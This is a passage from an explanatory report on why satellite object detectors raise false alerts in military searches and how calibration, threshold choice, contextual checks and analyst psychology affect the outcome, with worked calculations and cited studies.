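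Zhang and Su also moved people onto different backgrounds, which changed the detector's confidence even though the people had not changed. Warm pavement and recently parked vehicles can look much like a person at this resolution, so the score partly reflects what surrounds the target.

An object's position within the tile may also affect how well its score is calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detector scores are generally less well calibrated near the edges of an image than in the middle, and cutting a satellite scene into 2,800 tiles creates many more edges.

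### Correcting scores with a temperature

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*. Developers divide every logit by a single number, T, chosen to give the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, the crane's score of 0.88 becomes 0.73, and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced a classifier's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

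With a sigmoid score, the correction never changes the order of the detections. If the crane outscored a real ship before, it still does afterwards, so no threshold can remove the crane while keeping the ship. The analyst can use calibrated scores to judge how far to trust alerts with a given score, but not to identify which of them are wrong.

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to find T come from the same distribution as those the model will process in use. A search of a new area can break this assumption even if everything in it looks familiar. Suppose a correction works perfectly in busy ports, so that detections scoring 0.9 include nine real ships for every false alarm. Along an empty coast, real ships may be ten times rarer relative to look-alikes. Detections scoring 0.9 would then include nine real ships for every ten false alarms, and only 47 per cent would be correct.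 If ships were a hundred times rarer, the figure would be 8 per cent.

The images may also look different. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, warns that scores often become poorly calibrated there, that they can be too low as well as too high, and that the mismatch can vary with the type and size of object. Developers could find a new T, but they would need labelled images from the new area, which an analyst watching a closed military site is unlikely to have.

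Tests in other fields show how corrections fail:

- *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) took temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. Average calibration improved in some cases and worsened in others, but confidence in wrong answers rose consistently. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they made the model more confident whether it was right or wrong.
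- *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested corrections on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. Temperature scaling often helped, but much less when the damage was severe.
- *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a drone detector that was already well calibrated. The error rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. The fitted temperature, 0.626, would turn a score of 0.88 into 0.96.

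Even successful recalibration of the confidence scores does not fix the detector's mistakes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which recalibration made the scores more reliable in fog, but fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. It also notes that a threshold tuned once on familiar images does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that ordinary detectors do not estimate the probability that an unmarked region is empty, so developers have no such number to recalibrate. An analyst who sees no boxes at the Halvik quay can't tell from the display whether the detector found nothing there or scored a real ship just below the threshold.

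### The Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports a well-known military example of misplaced confidence. It was described by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who in 2021 was the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An experimental target recognition program had done well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but it was confident of being right 90 per cent of the time.

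Later accounts differ on the weapon. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes a surface-to-air missile. Defense One mentions surface-to-air missiles only in a separate passage about how hard it is to get training images of Chinese and Russian ones, which may have caused the confusion.

Neither article cites a published test report or gives the number of images, so the figures are hard to interpret. If 90 per cent was the average score and 25 per cent the share of detections that were correct, the calibration error was at least 0.65, higher than DETR's at night. But "accurate" could also have meant that missed missiles counted as errors. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to the angle alone. Simpson blamed the training data.

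The program was experimental, as was most of the Air Force's AI at the time. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the service had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except perhaps in classified ones. The test shows that a large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur in target recognition, but it does not show how common such gaps are in fielded detectors.

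### Searching for 20 targets

Even a detector with well-calibrated scores and few errors per tile can produce mostly false alerts if its targets are rare. Suppose the Halvik analyst has to search 10,000 square kilometres for missile launchers. A tile 192 metres wide covers 0.037 square kilometres, so the search takes about 271,000 tiles. If 20 launchers are present, two possible thresholds might give these results:

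| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False alert rate | 1 per 1,000 tiles | 1 per 10,000 tiles |
| True alerts | 18 | 12 |
| False alerts | 271 | 27 |
| Precision | 6% | 31% |
| Launchers missed | 2 | 8 |

In general:

precision = (recall × targets) ÷ (recall × targets + false alert rate × tiles)

The number of true alerts depends on how many targets exist, while the number of false alerts grows with the area searched. A vendor could truthfully say that the detector raises no false alert on 99.9 per cent of tiles at the lower threshold, even though 94 per cent of the analyst's alerts would be wrong. To reach 90 per cent precision without losing recall, the detector could raise only two false alerts in the whole search, or about one per 136,000 tiles.

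False alerts tend to cluster, as they did around harbours in Galois's radar test and around industrial zones in the French biodigester search, but the calculation spreads them evenly over the ground. An analyst might therefore get far fewer false alerts than the calculated average when searching farmland, and far more when searching ports.

### Time spent on false alerts

One of the few figures for how long it takes to reject a false alert comes from methane monitoring. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for gas leaks in data from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The team's analysts report an average of about 10 minutes to reject a false alarm and 26 minutes to verify and outline a real plume. To reject an ambiguous detection, they look at high-resolution images of the ground and check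 earlier scenes for the same pattern, much as an analyst would with the crane at Halvik.

These times are for gas plumes rather than vehicles, appear to be the analysts' own estimates, and leave out false alarms that a person can dismiss at a glance. With those cautions, the 271 false alerts at the lower threshold would take about 46 hours at 10.25 minutes each, and 27 would take under five. If four out of five of the 271 took only ten seconds each, the total would fall to about ten hours. That is still a large part of the 24 hours that US forces allow for a first report, and analysts who clear one false alert after another may become slower to act on true ones.

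Checking the alerts may still be much quicker than searching without a detector. Růžička and colleagues estimate that a fully manual search of EMIT data would take an analyst at least 60 to 70 minutes a day, against about 13 minutes for handling the system's alerts. But the system sends alerts only for its most certain detections, so it leaves out many smaller plumes that a person might have found.

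### Choosing a threshold

At Halvik, the lower threshold yields six more launchers than the stricter one and 244 more false alerts, or about 41 for each extra launcher. At the methane team's rate, each extra launcher would take about seven hours of analyst time. That may be worthwhile for a team hunting mobile launchers before an expected attack, but a team making a routine weekly count would probably choose the stricter threshold.

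*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* shows the same trade-off in a real detector. The system cropped images around detected ships for a satellite to send down. At a threshold of 0.10, it lost 17 per cent of the ships, and crops containing only false alarms made up 28 per cent of the transmitted volume. At 0.30, it lost 24 per cent of the ships, and those crops made up 17 per cent of the volume. The researchers chose 0.10 because a false alarm only wastes some bandwidth, while nobody on the ground can recover a ship whose image the satellite never sent.

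A threshold also needs checking whenever the software changes. The researchers had to convert their model to 8-bit arithmetic to fit the satellite's processor, and the conversion lowered most of its scores. With the threshold still at 0.30, missed ships rose from 267 to 394 and false alarms fell from 236 to 198. Lowering the threshold recovered most of the lost detections. An analyst used to the old version would have had no sign that a threshold of 0.30 now gave different results.

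Sometimes it is better to sort alerts by something other than the model's score. The methane system compares the light passing through each suspected plume with the known absorption pattern of methane. In a simulated review of the first 1,000 candidates in the queue, ordering by this comparison found 71 per cent more plumes than ordering by the model's confidence. The daily digest uses a strict cut-off on the same comparison. From January to March 2026 it raised 46 alerts, of which 43 were correct, one was wrong and two were doubtful. Vehicles have no equally distinctive signature in ordinary images, so independent evidence for them would have to come from other sources, such as earlier images or other sensors.

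### Benchmarks with missing ground and missing labels

Benchmarks usually contain far more targets per square kilometre than a real search. On a test set of 2,000 tiles containing 1,000 launchers, a detector with the same 90 per cent recall and one false alert per 1,000 tiles would find 900 launchers and raise two false alerts, for a precision of 99.8 per cent. In the earlier search, 94 per cent of the same detector's alerts were false because launchers were much rarer.

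Leaving out empty tiles has the same effect on a smaller scale. The ship detector's developers kept only 30 per cent of the tiles without ships, so that empty sea would not dominate the dataset. On the test tiles, the converted model's precision was 86 per cent, with 198 false alarms. If half of those fell on empty tiles, restoring the omitted tiles would bring the total to about 430 and cut precision to about 75 per cent. The developers scaled up their error rates to allow for this when they estimated results for whole scenes, but a buyer who saw only the test precision would not know to do the same.

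Average precision, the usual headline metric, depends only on how the confidence scores rank the detections, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. It also averages over every threshold, although the analyst works at only one. Some newer detectors, such as the language models tested in *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models* (2025), write out boxes as text and don't readily supply a confidence score. The paper proposes measures that ignore confidence, which makes comparisons fairer but leaves an analyst with no threshold to adjust.

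Labels can also be missing. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-label four widely used sets of ground-level photographs. Expert checks of random samples showed that the original labels missed 13 per cent of visible objects in COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and 41.5 per cent in KITTI, a set of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes areas that its makers had deliberately excluded from scoring. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, as are many vehicles seen from above.

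Missing labels distort precision and recall in opposite directions. Suppose an image set contains 100 vehicles and the labellers missed 15. A detector marks 80 of the vehicles, including 8 of the unlabelled ones, and makes 20 false detections. Its true precision and recall are both 80 per cent. The test counts the 8 unlabelled vehicles as false detections, so measured precision falls to 72 per cent. It also leaves out the 7 vehicles that both the labellers and the detector missed, so measured recall rises to 85 per cent. The inflated recall is more worrying for an analyst because it makes the detector look better at finding vehicles than it is.

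The effect can be large in overhead data. In the methane archive, 247 of 646 high-confidence detections from 2024 and 2025 matched no existing label and would have counted as false in an automatic test. The researchers inspected these 247 and judged 157 to be real plumes, rejected 37 and could not decide on 53.

Penquitt and colleagues found that detectors ranked in largely the same order after relabelling. A flawed benchmark may therefore still help a buyer choose between two products, even if it can't predict how many false alerts either will raise.

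### What a buyer should ask for

For someone choosing a detector, these figures would be more useful than average precision:

- **False alerts per 1,000 square kilometres** at the threshold the analysts will use, with separate figures for open water, harbours, towns and farmland. One false alert per 1,000 tiles of 192 metres is about 27 per 1,000 square kilometres.
- **Recall at the same threshold** for each type of target, with the number of real targets in the test.
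- **The share of detections that were correct in each score range**, measured in a region that the developers used neither for training nor for correcting the scores.
- **How the testers chose the ground and checked the labels**, including how many empty tiles they left out and whether anyone inspected the detections that matched no label.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a detector's performance. If a detector finds 18 of 20 launchers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. To support a claim of fewer than one false alert per 10,000 tiles with 95 per cent confidence, a vendor would need to test the detector on about 30,000 empty tiles without a single false alert. Those tiles would cover about 1,100 square kilometres, and the terrain would have to resemble the area the analysts will search.

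## Giving the detector more context

Even with better-calibrated scores and a well-chosen threshold, the detector can still rank the crane at Halvik above some real ships. To tell them apart, it needs information from outside the detection box. Developers can widen the view, check what is nearby, consult a map or earlier images, add another sensor, or run a second model on the detector's results.

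### Wider views

A highway can look like a runway in a shrunken image. Van Etten (2018), in *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks*, trained one detector on aeroplanes, boats, cars and airports together, and it marked stretches of road as airports. He considered collecting more training images, or deleting any "airport" 50 metres wide, but chose to train a second detector on airports alone. It processes lower-resolution images a few kilometres across and adds almost nothing to the running time, because a scene contains about a hundred times fewer 2,000-metre squares than 200-metre ones. He had only 37 airports for training and ten for testing. Because the two detectors run separately, the wider view may remove false airports but doesn't help with a fuel trailer that the vehicle detector has marked beside a runway.

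Newer designs pass information from the wide view to the close one. *A Global-Local Cross-Attention Network for Ultra-high Resolution Remote Sensing Image Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a network in which one branch processes a shrunken copy of the whole image, another processes detailed crops, and an attention step connects them. *xT* (2024) adds a small network that shares features among all the crops. Other designs widen the receptive field within a tile. *UFO-DETR* (2026), a detector for tiny objects in drone images, has a backbone with large convolution windows whose effective width varies with the scene. *MKSNet* (2025) notes that large windows need more computation.

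Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, measured how much the wide view contributes. They collected satellite images, each covering about four square kilometres, of 800 industrial sites in the United States, India and China, and had a program sort the sites into six types, such as coal power plants and oil refineries. The program uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to check whether each part on a list is visible, once in the whole image, shrunk to 224 pixels wide, and once in a close-up. To find the close-up, it divides the image into quarters, picks the one most likely to contain the part, and repeats until the crop suits the part's size. For the smallest parts this takes five steps, while checking every crop at every level would take 341.

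With close-ups alone, the program scored 55.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 78.6 with the whole image alone and 80.2 with both. The close-ups may have scored poorly partly because some showed the wrong quarter of the image. Still, most of the program's accuracy in naming a site clearly came from the whole image. The whole image would help much less with identifying a truck, because each pixel of the shrunken version covers about nine metres of ground.

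### Checking for related objects nearby

A second program can rescore a detection based on what it finds nearby. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, over about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that contained 16 known missile sites. Their site detector, trained on 101 Chinese sites outside the area, found all 16 but also flagged 338 places that were not missile sites.

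The program then took a sharper image of the ground around each candidate and ran separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. It counted what they found within 150 metres. A small neural network, trained on the same counts at sites elsewhere, decided which candidates to keep. The results depended on what the program counted:

| Rule for keeping a candidate | Real sites kept, of 16 | False sites left | Precision |
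|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 5% |
| Clusters of component detections | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Individual component detections | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Launch pads only, with a simple threshold | 13 | 9 | 59% |

The researchers tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites, so the gain in a new region would probably be smaller. Even so, removing 299 of 338 false sites without losing a real one is a large improvement for an analyst who has to check them all.

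They also tried using the components to reorder the list without deleting anything, which raised the average position of a real site from about 63rd to 16th. Reordering takes the analyst longer than deletion if she works through the whole list, but it keeps unusual sites on the list.

The method suits targets with recognisable parts in a regular layout, such as a missile site with launch pads. A single launcher parked under trees may have nothing around it to count. At Halvik, a program could lower the score of a "ship" with crane rails underneath, but somebody would first have to build a detector for crane rails.

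### Maps and geographic priors

Maps supply context even when the surroundings in the image are uninformative. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a photograph known to come from a city street, where a lion is very unlikely. A *geographic prior* expresses this as a number: how common the sought object is in a certain kind of place, compared with its look-alikes, before anyone considers the detector's output. The calculation is Bayes' rule in odds form:

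odds after detection = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the detector gives this output for a real target than for a look-alike. Suppose it gives a certain high score to 60 per cent of missile launchers and to 0.3 per cent of the trucks, trailers and containers that resemble them. The ratio is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The same score then means different things in different places:

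| Place | Prior odds, launchers to look-alikes | Odds after detection | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison | 1 to 20 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Container port | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Container port, after a report that launchers have left the garrison | 1 to 50 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the software sends an alert only when a detection is more than 50 per cent likely to be real, it reports the launcher at the garrison and suppresses an identical one at the port. The rule is correct on average, since five out of six such detections at the port would be false. But the lower probability assigned to detections at the port also helps an army that hides a real launcher among the containers.

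The prior odds are hard to estimate. Developers can count launchers and look-alikes among detections that analysts have already checked, but if nobody has searched ports carefully, the records will contain few launchers in ports and the estimate for ports will be too low. The detector's output may also already reflect the surroundings. If the detector learned in training to associate launchers with garrison concrete, multiplying its output by the prior odds counts the garrison setting twice.

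Coarse map layers can cause errors. Ships are common at quays, so a layer that marked the Halvik waterfront only as "quay" would make the detector more likely to mistake the crane for a ship. A nautical chart showing mud at low tide on that side would make that mistake less likely.

Developers can also give site facts to a vision-language model as text. *GeoArbiter* (2026) supplied database facts about facilities in satellite images and tried different instructions for weighing them against the image. Qwen2.5-VL was 81 per cent accurate with no instruction, 82.5 per cent with an instruction to put the database first and 80.5 per cent with one to put the image first. InternVL3's accuracy fell by 1.5 points with the first instruction and 1.75 with the second. Such instructions seem to give a user much less control than changing the prior odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

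### Earlier images and repeated passes

Repeated passes did not stop Pearl and colleagues' wildfire system from mistaking islands for fires. The software for FireSat, a planned constellation of 50 fire-detecting satellites, instead compares each new image with the previous 1,000 of the same place, according to Pearl and colleagues. A new fire would be missing from those earlier images, while an island would appear in all of them. A single FireSat prototype launched in March 2025, so the design has little operating history so far.

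The same comparison could filter out the crane at Halvik if its boom had often been in that position. It could also filter out a launcher that had stood in the same shed doorway for months, and it would flag a new crane as a change. It detects novelty, so an analyst still has to decide whether the new object is a target.

The software also needs a rule for passes on which it finds nothing. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a walking robot that searches outdoor areas for hazardous objects. The robot's map counts an empty view as evidence of absence only where an object of a given size would have been detectable. It separates places the robot has inspected well enough from places where the evidence is inconclusive. By the same logic, a satellite pass should leave the probability of a ship at Halvik unchanged if thick cloud blocks the view.

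On drone video, software can check how a detected object moves over a few seconds. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) tested such a check on 4,200 frames that contained no people. With a person detector's threshold set at 0.3, the check cut false detections from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut them much further, to 0.012 without the check and 0.004 with it, though a higher threshold normally also makes the detector miss more people. Because the footage contained no people, the test could not measure how many real people the check would reject. The check also cannot help with parked vehicles, since they don't move.

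### Adding another sensor

Radar works at night and through cloud, and it responds to shape and material, whereas a camera records colour and brightness. If an independent radar detection were ten times more likely for a launcher than for a look-alike, it would multiply the odds by ten. The odds that the suspected launcher at the port is real would rise from 1:5 to 2:1, which is a rise in probability from 17 to 67 per cent.

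The calculation works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. A steel container with the outline of a launcher could mislead both, and the radar detection would then add much less than a factor of ten. The Halvik crane is a long steel object over water, so it might well look like a ship on radar too. The images may also be taken hours apart, and a ship can leave its berth in between.

Even with a well-chosen sensor, some objects look like the target. Pearl and colleagues used short-wave infrared because flames emit strongly in that band and the radiation passes through smoke and haze better than visible light, but islands were still mistaken for fires. For the crane, the presence or absence of a ship's transponder signal would be more independent of the camera than radar is.

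### A second check by a vision-language model

A vision-language model can apply several kinds of context at once, because a user can describe them in words. Developers usually lower the detector's threshold so that it misses fewer objects, then have the vision-language model reject the extra false detections. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) used this method on ordinary photographs, with a detector threshold of 0.2 and GPT-5-mini as the filter. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gave its checking model both the cropped object and a written description of the whole photograph. At Halvik, the model would receive a cropped image of the pale shape and a description of the quay, the rails and the silos.

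It is less clear how well this would work on overhead images, because several of the relevant studies used the model for a different task. *From YOLO to VLMs* (2025) used vision-language models in place of a detector to find wastewater treatment plants in satellite images of the Middle East and North Africa. Without examples, the models with the highest recall found 89 to 97 per cent of the plants, against 82 per cent for an ordinary YOLOv8 detector, but roughly half of what they marked was wrong. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised precision from 50 to 86 per cent for Gemma 3 and from 54 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, compared with 59 per cent for YOLOv8. The examples barely helped Qwen 2.5 VL, whose false positives fell from 792 to 731. As with other benchmarks, precision would probably be lower in a real search.

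*Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) came closer to a second check. It drew a YOLO detector's boxes on images and had vision-language models count the objects. With the boxes, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average counting error fell from 35 to 16, and on degraded images from 104 to 11. The model sometimes corrected the detector's count, both upward and downward. But the total can be correct despite errors, since one false box and one missed vehicle cancel out.

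Other results suggest that a check of this kind needs preparation for overhead images:

- *LLM-Assisted Semantic Guidance for Sparsely Annotated Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) had models list the types of object in 21,046 aerial images. Six untuned models gave wrong lists for 42 to 65 per cent of them, and a model tuned for the task did so for 26 per cent.
- *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) retrieved similar images from an archive and added them to the prompt. With four of them, a small Qwen2-VL model's accuracy rose from 56 to 80 per cent. The archive supplied similar scenes, not earlier passes over the same place.

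Many of these models are small or old. When Mondal and colleagues replaced Gemma 4 with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the F1 score for naming industrial sites rose from 80.2 to 95.7. This suggests that a stronger model could help check what kind of site surrounds a detection, but the score does not measure how well the model would judge the detection itself.

Objects that resemble the target are the hardest for a checking model to reject. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) asked a vision-language model whether a described object was present in an ordinary photograph. When the object was absent but shared a category with something in the picture, the model correctly answered "no" 91 per cent of the time. But none of the checks in the study was reliable on a deliberately difficult set of images.

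The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which rejections to trust. Mondal and colleagues collected 35,200 answers from Gemma 4 on whether a part was visible. The stated confidence was at least 0.9 in 98.7 per cent of them, and it averaged 0.934 for parts the model classified as present and 0.933 for those it classified as absent. Replacing the stated confidence with the probability that the model internally assigned to the word "yes" raised the F1 score on whole images from 75.9 to 78.6.

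### When the target is out of place

The main objection to all these methods is that context removes false positives by favouring what is usual for a place, while analysts often look for things that are unusual, concealed or faked. As the port example shows, the discount is largest for a launcher that somebody has deliberately moved to an unlikely place. Being at a garrison counts in favour of an inflatable launcher as much as a real one, so a decoy that looks real enough to get the same score also gets 91 per cent.

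Vision-language models make a similar mistake even when no one sets a prior. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four models 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that fitted the scene, such as whether a baseball bat was present on a baseball field. They then used the same photographs to ask about objects that were present but unexpected, or plausible but absent. F1 scores fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60, with GPT-5 dropping from 100 to 61. Guessing would score about 50.

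Li and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two sources of evidence, the object's pixels and the surrounding scene. When the pixels are unclear, the model relies on the scene, so it may miss a train in an office or report a ball that is not on the field. In *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) judged examples by eye and came to a compatible conclusion, that GPT-4o relied mainly on cues from the whole image in most recognition tasks.

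The drop to 60 probably overstates the effect. Fifty questions is a small test, and unexpected objects may also have been smaller or harder to see. On 2,000 questions built to create the same conflict, GPT-5 scored 79 and the best model 80. Li and colleagues also improved one model by training it on 600 such examples. These were ordinary photographs, and nobody in them was trying to hide anything. But small vehicles are often unclear in satellite images, and that is when the surrounding scene should matter most.

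The software could report evidence from the object and evidence from its context separately. For the suspected launcher at the port, it could show an object score equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 200 and a context score equivalent to odds of 1 to 1,000, which combine to give a probability of about 17 per cent. An analyst making a routine count could rank detections by the combined probability, while one looking for hidden launchers could start with objects that have a high object score and a low context score.

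This need not be too much work. At 17 per cent, she would check about six detections for each real launcher, far fewer than at the 6 per cent precision in the earlier search example. Much of the harm in the port case comes from applying a fixed 50 per cent threshold to the combined score, and the software can use context without that threshold.

Separating the scores is harder than displaying two numbers, because a detector that has learned to use the background produces an object score that already contains some context. A tight crop removes most of that context, but also removes the shadow and wheel tracks that help identify a vehicle. Cannaday and colleagues kept the site detector's output separate from the counts of nearby components until a late step, and Mondal and colleagues did the same with the wide and close views, so the design is feasible. Both studies measured the accuracy of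 the final output, and Li and colleagues tested only models. None of the three gave analysts separate scores, so they do not show whether doing so would help analysts find more hidden targets.

### What these methods still leave out

Wider views and checks for nearby objects use only what is visible in the image. Maps and databases add recorded information about a site, which may be out of date, and image archives show how the site looked in the past. A vision-language model can take in all of these as pictures or text, but only if another program or a person finds the relevant material first.

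The largest gap is reporting from other sources. If an informant reported that the army's trucks were at the depot, none of the methods tested above would give the detector that information unless someone entered the report. Ownership and purpose are also mostly missing. A land-use map might label the yard at Halvik "commercial" without naming its owner or showing who has hired the trucks this week.

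## How false detections change what analysts look at and believe

Maps, image archives and checking models remove some false detections, and the analyst has to judge the rest. Her judgment of each one depends partly on earlier alerts. If the last ten "ships" at Halvik were pontoons, she may leave the next alert until the end of her shift, even if it marks a real ship. This is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond more slowly or less often to alerts, including true ones, after many false ones. She may also accept the crane as a ship without opening an earlier image, because the detector is usually right about large vessels. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. One person can show both in the same hour, even though they look like opposites.

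### Sensitivity and the criterion

An analyst who accepts few false alerts may be good at recognising them, or she may reject nearly everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these cases with two measures. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell targets from look-alikes, and the *criterion* is how much evidence she requires before she says "target".

The theory treats the impression an object makes on her as a number. Look-alikes give numbers centred on 0 and real targets give numbers centred on a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"). Both vary from case to case along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She says "target" whenever the number exceeds her criterion. A tester can work out both quantities from two rates, the share of real targets she accepts (hit rate) and the share of look-alikes she accepts (false alarm rate):

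d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a detector sends her 1,000 launcher alerts, of which 100 are real, and her d′ is 2.5. Two possible criteria give these results:

| | Criterion at 1.25 | Criterion at 2.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers accepted, of 100 | 89 | 64 |
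| False alerts accepted, of 900 | 95 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 106 | 51 |

If all mistakes cost the same, 2.13 is the best she can do. The general rule is:

best criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(false alerts ÷ real alerts × cost ratio) ÷ d′

The cost ratio is the harm of accepting a false alert divided by the harm of rejecting a real target. With nine false alerts for each real one and equally harmful errors, the best criterion is 1.25 + 2.2 ÷ 2.5 = 2.13. If rejecting a real target is nine times as harmful as accepting a false alert, the logarithm becomes zero and the best criterion returns to 1.25.

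An analyst who grows more sceptical after many false alerts may be reacting sensibly to how few alerts are real. She would want still more evidence in the earlier launcher search, where only 6 per cent of alerts were correct. But she then rejects 36 of every 100 real launchers, which is far too many if each one matters. Only higher sensitivity would let her both accept fewer false alerts and reject fewer real launchers, and that requires better images, more context or more time to look.

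### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. People show *compliance* when they tend to act because it sounds, and *reliance* when they tend to carry on with something else because it is silent. At Halvik, the analyst complies when she opens the alert about the quay, and relies on the detector when she skips the unmarked end of the harbour. Ideally, her compliance would depend on the detector's precision, and her reliance would depend on how often unmarked places are empty. False positives would then lower only her compliance, and misses would lower only her reliance.

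Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read dial, and had to press a key if the reading left its safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm, while the other three had a recorded voice that announced failures. The voice was always correct for one group, gave 32 false alarms and no misses for another, and had 32 misses and no false alarms for the last. Both faulty alarms were right in 60 per cent of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

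| Alarm | Sensitivity (d′) | Seconds to report a failure that the alarm announced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (matching trials, no alarm) |
| Always correct | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Students whose alarm often gave false warnings did worse than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93 per cent of its correct warnings, but they showed a mild cry-wolf effect. They took four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect alarm, presumably because they read the dial first.

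The same eight students were slow to believe the alarm when it was right, but they also reported a failure after 35 per cent of the false alarms. An unaided student with a d′ of 3.03 and a criterion midway between the two curves would make that mistake in only 6 or 7 per cent of quiet trials.

The false alarms seem to have reduced these students' reliance too. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the dial until the alarm sounded. Yet even before any alarm, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses (a difference that could be due to chance) and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both kinds of dependence. They also consider that the students may have been reading the dial in advance to be ready, which would have been sensible, since the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80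 trials. Under either explanation, the false alarms took attention from the other task.

An earlier eye-tracking study suggests the same. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave people flying a simulated drone an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time. When the aid gave frequent false alerts, people looked more at the raw readings and less at their other work, though the study was too small to be conclusive.

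Other evidence suggests that compliance is more stable than the cry-wolf account implies. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, found it relatively stable when people scanned a display with the help of alerts. Dixon's students, who agreed with the alarm 93 per cent of the time, were hardly ignoring it either. But 40 of their 72 alarms were real, a precision of 56 per cent, and the scored trials lasted only 40 minutes, whereas an analyst may face much lower precision for months.

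### When a poor aid still helps

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear security laboratory, got a very different result. They were studying how computer vision might help with nuclear safeguards, the international checks that countries use civilian nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues had online participants look for a perfect T among grey shapes with off-centre crossbars, which the researchers called Ls. In some conditions, a box supposedly marked the T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to control how often the "model" was wrong.

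Without boxes, participants judged 79 per cent of images correctly. They did better with boxes that were right only half the time, and better still as the boxes became more accurate. But Dixon's students did worse with an alarm that was right 60 per cent of the time than with no alarm, so a buyer cannot tell from an aid's accuracy alone whether it will help.

The difference probably lies in how easily people could check the aid. The T was hard to find but easy to recognise. In an earlier briefing, *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (2020), the Sandia team broke accuracy down by type of error:

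| Image | What the boxes marked | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a T | No aid | 74% |
| Contains a T | The T | Over 90% |
| Contains a T | Nothing | 75% |
| Contains a T | An L | About 68% |
| No T | No aid | 91% |
| No T | An L | About 91% |

Correct boxes helped a lot, and most wrong ones did little harm. If the boxes marked the T in half of the images that contained one, marked an L in a quarter and marked nothing in the rest, participants would average about 81 per cent, compared with 74 per cent without the boxes. Misses were more harmful in later experiments. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2021) reports that misses lowered accuracy on images with a T however good the aid was, whereas false boxes lowered accuracy on images without a T only when the aid was at its most accurate.

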